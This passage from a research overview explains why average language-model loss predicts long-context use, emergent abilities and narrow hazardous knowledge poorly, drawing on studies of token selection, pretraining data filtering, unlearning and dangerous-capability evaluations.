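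Most of this improvement came from the early accuracy scores. A version of the network given no losses achieved about 90% of it, so adding the token probabilities reduced the error by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Giving the network the average probability instead of the separate ones did not help. Individual token losses therefore contain information that the average lacks, but a developer could get most of it by testing the model early in training. Token losses might be more useful for predicting an ability that small models don't have, because early test scores would all be at chance. The study did not test that case separately.

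### Tokens that need distant text

Selecting tokens has helped most in measuring how well models use long documents. Most tokens in a long document are easy to predict from the last few sentences, so a model that uses nothing earlier can still have a low average loss. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA 2, which can use only 4,096 tokens of context, had about the same perplexity as models with much longer context windows.

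*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang et al., 2024) introduced LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on tokens whose prediction depends on distant text. To find these tokens, a reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full document and once with only the recent part. LongPPL keeps a token if the full document makes it much easier to predict. Other models' perplexity on these tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with their scores on a long-document benchmark, while ordinary perplexity predicted such scores poorly.

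The selected tokens are a very small part of the text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applies the method to 10,000 government reports of about 32,750 tokens each. It keeps tokens on which the reference model's loss is below 2 nats with the full document and more than 2 nats higher with only 4,096 tokens of context, which means the distant text makes the correct token at least 7.4 times as likely. Only 1.42% of tokens qualify. If a model's loss on all of them rose by 3 nats because it stopped using distant text, the average loss on the reports would rise by 0.04 nats.

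Having so few tokens also makes the measurement noisier. The number of selected tokens per report ranged from 6 to 7,127. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that estimates from texts with fewer than 10 selected tokens were often unstable and sometimes extremely high, so it excludes those texts.

LongPPL measures whether a finished model can use long documents, but developers would like to know much earlier. They usually train a model on fairly short passages and extend its context window near the end. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements before the extension predict how well it will work. They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same data with the same tokenizer. The models differed mainly in four design choices that affect attention, the part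 of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens. All four choices appear in well-known models.

After the same extension, scores on HELMET, a test with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The table shows how much of this variation each measure accounts for.

| Measure | R² with the final HELMET score |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of the first stage of training | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the extension | 0.06 |
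| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, the best of 11 kinds of text | 0.39 |
| Loss on the correct answers to 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| HELMET score with 8,000-token documents, before the extension | 0.32 |
| Number of the four harmful design choices in the model | 0.67 |

Counting the design choices predicted the final score better than any measure of loss did. Perplexity had little or no correlation with that score, even on academic papers and code, which seem to need long-range context.

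These R² values are low partly because the models' average losses on the short benchmarks were so similar before the extension, differing by only a few hundredths of a bit per byte. The correlation would probably be higher across models with a wider range of losses. But developers often have to choose between models like these, and the loss was almost no help in predicting a difference of 26.5 points. Extending the context window early in training and testing the result did work. In the runs that Bertsch and colleagues continued for longer, the gap between a good and a bad design was already present by 140 billion tokens.

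### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The ten-token example is also central to a dispute about *emergent abilities*, on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 of them in 2022. The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many were a mirage created by how answers were scored. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement on each token will look like a jump.

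The same can happen on tests with one-token answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model as having a continuous underlying score and succeeding only when that score passes a threshold. Suppose the scores on a set of questions follow a bell curve whose centre rises by one standard deviation with each tenfold increase in compute. The share above the threshold could then go from 2% to 16%, 50% and 84%.

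Jumps of this kind disappear when researchers replace the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, such as the loss on the answer. They can also disappear when researchers use a larger test, because a success rate of 0.03% looks like zero on a small one. These changes make the ability easier to predict, but the jump still matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so someone who needs working programs would see a model go from useless to useful over a fairly short range of scale.

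*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only when a model's training loss falls below a certain level. This threshold remains even when the abilities are measured with continuous scores.

The probabilities a model gives to wrong answers can explain why a continuous score stays flat and then moves. The Brier score, for example, takes the model's probabilities for the listed choices, scaled to sum to 1, and adds up their squared differences from the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. A model that can't tell four choices apart gives each a probability of 0.25 and scores 0.75. Its score stays there even if it learns to give all four choices more probability relative to answers that are not on the list, although the loss on the correct answer falls. Whether a jump "vanishes" can therefore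 depend on which continuous score researchers choose, and a falling loss on the correct answer doesn't prove that the model is getting closer to choosing it.

The loss itself can also jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but sharp changes also occur in continuous scores, in losses on single examples and in models' internal activity. The loss on the algorithmic tasks that Naidu and colleagues studied is a clear example. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous properties of a small model's text, such as word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. This is weaker evidence about abilities, since those properties don't measure whether the model can do a task.

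Both sides are therefore right about some tasks. When every token of a long answer must be correct, a continuous score often turns a surprising jump into a predictable curve. When the loss on a task stays flat, rescaling the final score will not give advance warning of improvement, and researchers would need another sign of progress, such as the intermediate results that Naidu and colleagues found inside their models.

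### Choosing tokens after seeing the results

Anyone who searches through enough tokens will find some whose loss happens to rank models in the same order as their test scores. Suppose a researcher has six models and a million token instances, and the losses are pure noise. The loss will still rank the six models in the same order as their scores on about one token in 720, or nearly 1,400 tokens. The average loss on those tokens will also rank the six models perfectly, but it will place a seventh model no better than guessing would.

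This mistake is easier to make with real losses, because most of them fall with scale, and so do error rates on most tests. Thousands of different token subsets, including some unrelated to the ability being tested, will therefore have losses that correlate strongly with almost any score.

How researchers choose the tokens therefore matters more than how well the result fits. LongPPL is fairly safe because it selects tokens by comparing a reference model's losses with and without distant text, without using the test scores, though researchers could still tune its thresholds until the correlation looked good. *Capability Salience Vector* carries more risk because it fits its weights to the scores, so only the errors on models left out of the fitting count as evidence. The best check is to set the tokens or weights using small models and then use them to predict the scores of larger ones. Researchers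 who try several subsets should report all of them.

A subset of tokens that works for one ability can also fail for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used LongPPL to compare ways of writing out step-by-step reasoning, a problem without long documents. With Gemma 3 4B, the rank correlation was 0.60 to 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

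## Why does average loss say little about narrow dangerous abilities?

Developers and governments want to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Text about these subjects is a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so even a large improvement in predicting it barely changes the average loss.

Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from a specialist subject, and learning the subject lowers a model's loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats. The model then gives each of those tokens 7.4 times as much probability, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002 nats. If the average loss was 2 nats, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for parameter count implies that 0.013% more parameters would lower it by the same amount.

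Repeating a training run with a new random seed changes the average loss far more than the reduction in the example. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens five times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the loss across these runs was 0.00267 nats, about 130 times the reduction in the example.

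| Share of tokens on the subject | Fall in average loss if each improves by 2 nats | Fall as a share of the standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.075% |

A developer would need about 140,000 runs with the subject and as many without it to detect the fall in the third row by comparing average losses. This assumes that detection requires a difference of twice its standard error.

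The variation also appears in larger models. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that, at 1.17 billion parameters, losses across three seeds differed by up to 0.0035 with one method and 0.0085 with another. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens had a standard deviation of 0.008. The largest models may vary less, but even a hundredth of the variation that Ajroldi and colleagues measured would exceed the saving.

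Following a single run avoids differences between seeds, but the loss on many other tokens changes at the same time, so the average can't show which tokens account for a fall of 0.00002 nats.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's loss on a broad range of text falls predictably with scale, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. They argue that any one task is a "tiny slice" of what the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes smoothly. They compare this to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

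One example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

Part of this jump comes from counting only completely correct answers. If accuracy equals the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, the loss per answer fell fairly steadily, from at least 4.6 nats to 2.5 and then to 0.2. But three-digit sums are rare in ordinary text, so the average loss would hide improvement on them, whether steady or sudden.

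Ganguli and colleagues chose harmless examples and warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way. They also point out that developers may not know what a model can do until someone gives it the right input. For example, the makers of the video game *AI Dungeon* had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

Average loss is similarly limited to the subjects in the validation text. If one token in 100,000 is about a given subject, a million tokens would contain about ten on average, but quite possibly none, because tokens on one subject tend to appear together in the same document.

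### Removing a subject from the training data

Researchers can remove hazardous text before training to test whether hazardous knowledge changes separately from general performance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist biology terms. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, while looser filters used a classifier to put some of them back.

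They measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions cover knowledge that is related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, so that the test doesn't publish dangerous information.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document with a classifier, then trained one model without the documents that scored above a threshold and another on unfiltered data, using the same number of documents for each.

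| Experiment | WMDP score, unfiltered | WMDP score, filtered | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strictest filter | 39.7% | 29.9% | 56.1% → 55.5% on four benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | No significant drop in benchmark scores, or in perplexity on prose and code |

Guessing gives 25% on these questions, so the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The model's general score fell by half a point. Models trained with the three looser filters had slightly higher general scores than the unfiltered model, so the half-point drop may be due to chance.

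General performance held up even though the filter was crude. On a test set, the list of terms flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

O'Brien and colleagues judged general performance by benchmarks rather than average loss, whereas Chen and colleagues measured average loss as perplexity. A developer who compared Anthropic's two models by perplexity on prose and code would have missed the difference in hazardous knowledge. But even the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, and filtering lowered the score by only 2.9 percentage points.

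These experiments changed the training data while keeping the amount of training the same. They show that two models can have similar general performance but different hazardous knowledge. They don't show that general performance and hazardous knowledge diverge when a developer trains larger models on the same data.

Filtering also seems to work less well against narrower behaviours than against broad domains of knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers' filters may not be tailored to particular hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and "not safe for work" content from a model's training text. It also describes a plan to add detection tailored to individual harms.

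### Fine-tuning, search tools and rare text

What a model can do also depends on what people add to it after training. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 biology questions from research paper abstracts. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A search tool could therefore supply some of the knowledge that filtering had removed, and a loss measured without that tool would understate what the model can do with it. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model might offer limited extra help in such cases, because a person could use the search tool directly.

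Fine-tuning can also restore an ability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They hid the medical tokens from some models throughout training. They trained another model on all the tokens and then applied RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject.

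A model's high loss can be a poor guide to how quickly it will regain an ability. The RMU model had a substantially higher loss on medical text than the filtered models. But when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text, the RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up with an ordinary model than the model trained without medical tokens did.

A hazardous task may also need many correct steps in a row, so a model can fail at it almost every time even as its loss on each step falls. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

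Models may learn some abilities from very little text. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents that occasionally contained a short French passage, and later found that it had picked up basic French. It is unclear how little text is enough for hazardous abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. If they can, a developer may not know which tokens to watch.

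### What developers and governments use instead

Developers' safety frameworks set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, and they define danger by what people could do with the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes thresholds from Anthropic's framework, including the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to automate or greatly enhance sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks.

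Such thresholds are hard to turn into measurements. The same review scored Anthropic 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. Only one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, had a fairly precise definition, and Anthropic had not explained how it would measure that one.

Developers sometimes strengthen safeguards without knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues write that in 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

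Developers can also test what a model knows about a hazardous subject, as Anthropic did with WMDP, but some questions in such tests can be answered without that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP, well above what their unfiltered model scored on their corrected versions of the test. For one of those versions, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

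WMDP also mainly tests a model's knowledge. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for testing whether a model can carry out a hazardous task, such as writing code that successfully attacks deliberately vulnerable programs in a sealed environment. It proposes that such tests replace fixed measures such as the number of operations used in training.

Governments have used those measures as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A regulator can apply a rule like this before anyone has tested the model or agreed on which abilities are dangerous.

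But training compute doesn't reflect what data a model was trained on. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* each took about 3 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly 1/300 of the European threshold, but their scores on hazardous knowledge differed by almost 10 points. A compute threshold also doesn't account for what a small model could do after someone fine-tunes it on specialist text.

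### When average loss and compute are useful

General and hazardous abilities usually improve together. A model that gets better at reading scientific papers, writing code and following long instructions becomes more useful for both harmless and harmful projects. Ganguli and colleagues note that larger models typically improve significantly across tasks. In the OPT models, average accuracy on 74 tasks closely tracked perplexity. A large fall in average loss is therefore a good reason to test for dangerous abilities again, provided the mixture of training data has stayed the same.

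Average loss is more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is safe. Later tests can correct a false alarm, but missing a dangerous model is worse, so developers should set a cautious trigger for testing and test often. In the addition example, a developer who tested only the 13- and 175-billion-parameter models would see accuracy jump from 8% to 80% between one test and the next. Testing at every doubling in size would add three measurements in between.

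The same approach can work with compute, since developers know before training starts roughly how much they will use. They can schedule tests at chosen points in a run and prepare safeguards. This works less well if they change the training data, or if a new way of fine-tuning the model or connecting it to tools makes it more capable without more pretraining.

### Loss on specialist text

Measuring the loss only on text about the subject avoids the dilution. The validation text that Ajroldi and colleagues used had 838 million tokens, so a subject that makes up one in every 100,000 tokens would have about 8,400. If the losses on those tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 nats, their mean would have a standard error of about 0.03 nats. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but a fall of 2 nats would still be easy to see. The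 loss on one subject also varies more between seeds than the overall average, but its standard deviation would have to be several hundred times that of the average to hide a 2-nat fall.

Rathi and Radford come closest to testing this idea. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data without medical text, and measured each model's loss separately on medical, biological and general academic articles. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove misclassified articles, then removed unrelated tokens from the rest. Without the token removal, a model could lower its loss on a medical article just by getting better at predicting ordinary English.

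In early experiments, the researchers' smaller models did too badly on medical questions to show whether filtering had any effect, so the researchers compared them by their loss on medical text, which was still useful at those sizes.

Filtering raised the medical loss more in larger models. After training without medical tokens, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents instead of single tokens reduced this effective compute only about 30-fold. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because the models in the study span only about a 900-fold range of compute if compute grows with the square of model size.

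At the largest size, the results of other tests were consistent with the loss. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and gave much worse answers to common health questions than the ordinary model, but did about as well on subjects outside biology and medicine. These tests matter because the training method stops a model from learning to predict medical tokens, so the loss on those tokens could rise more than the underlying ability falls.

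*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests models whose developers can switch off a capability, such as virology or cybersecurity, after training. In three example sentences, one per subject, switching off the matching capability raised the loss mostly on tokens related to that subject. These examples are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the dilution calculation's assumption that a narrow ability affects few tokens.

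Developers can also use specialist loss to find hazardous text. In one method, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful documents and flagged any new document that the fine-tuned model predicted much better than the original model did. This comparison resembles the excess loss in Rho-1. The method was less accurate on their test documents than either of two classifiers that judged the content against written rules.

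Whether specialist loss can give early warning of a dangerous ability is a separate question. In broad academic subjects, Held and colleagues found that loss on the answer options predicted accuracy, including for models from other developers. Scale accounted for 61% of the variation in loss on the full text of each option, but only 28% of the variation in loss on the option's letter. Their results on worrying statements concern what a model tends to agree with, not what it can do.

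Rathi and Radford did not test for dangerous abilities because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have them. They also compared models trained with and without medical data, which is different from predicting when an ordinary model will become capable. A test of whether loss gives early warning would use small models to set the specialist text and a loss threshold in advance, then check whether larger models pass the practical tests at the predicted point. It should include fine-tuned models and models with search tools, because the RMU result shows that loss before fine-tuning can be misleading even on exactly the right text.
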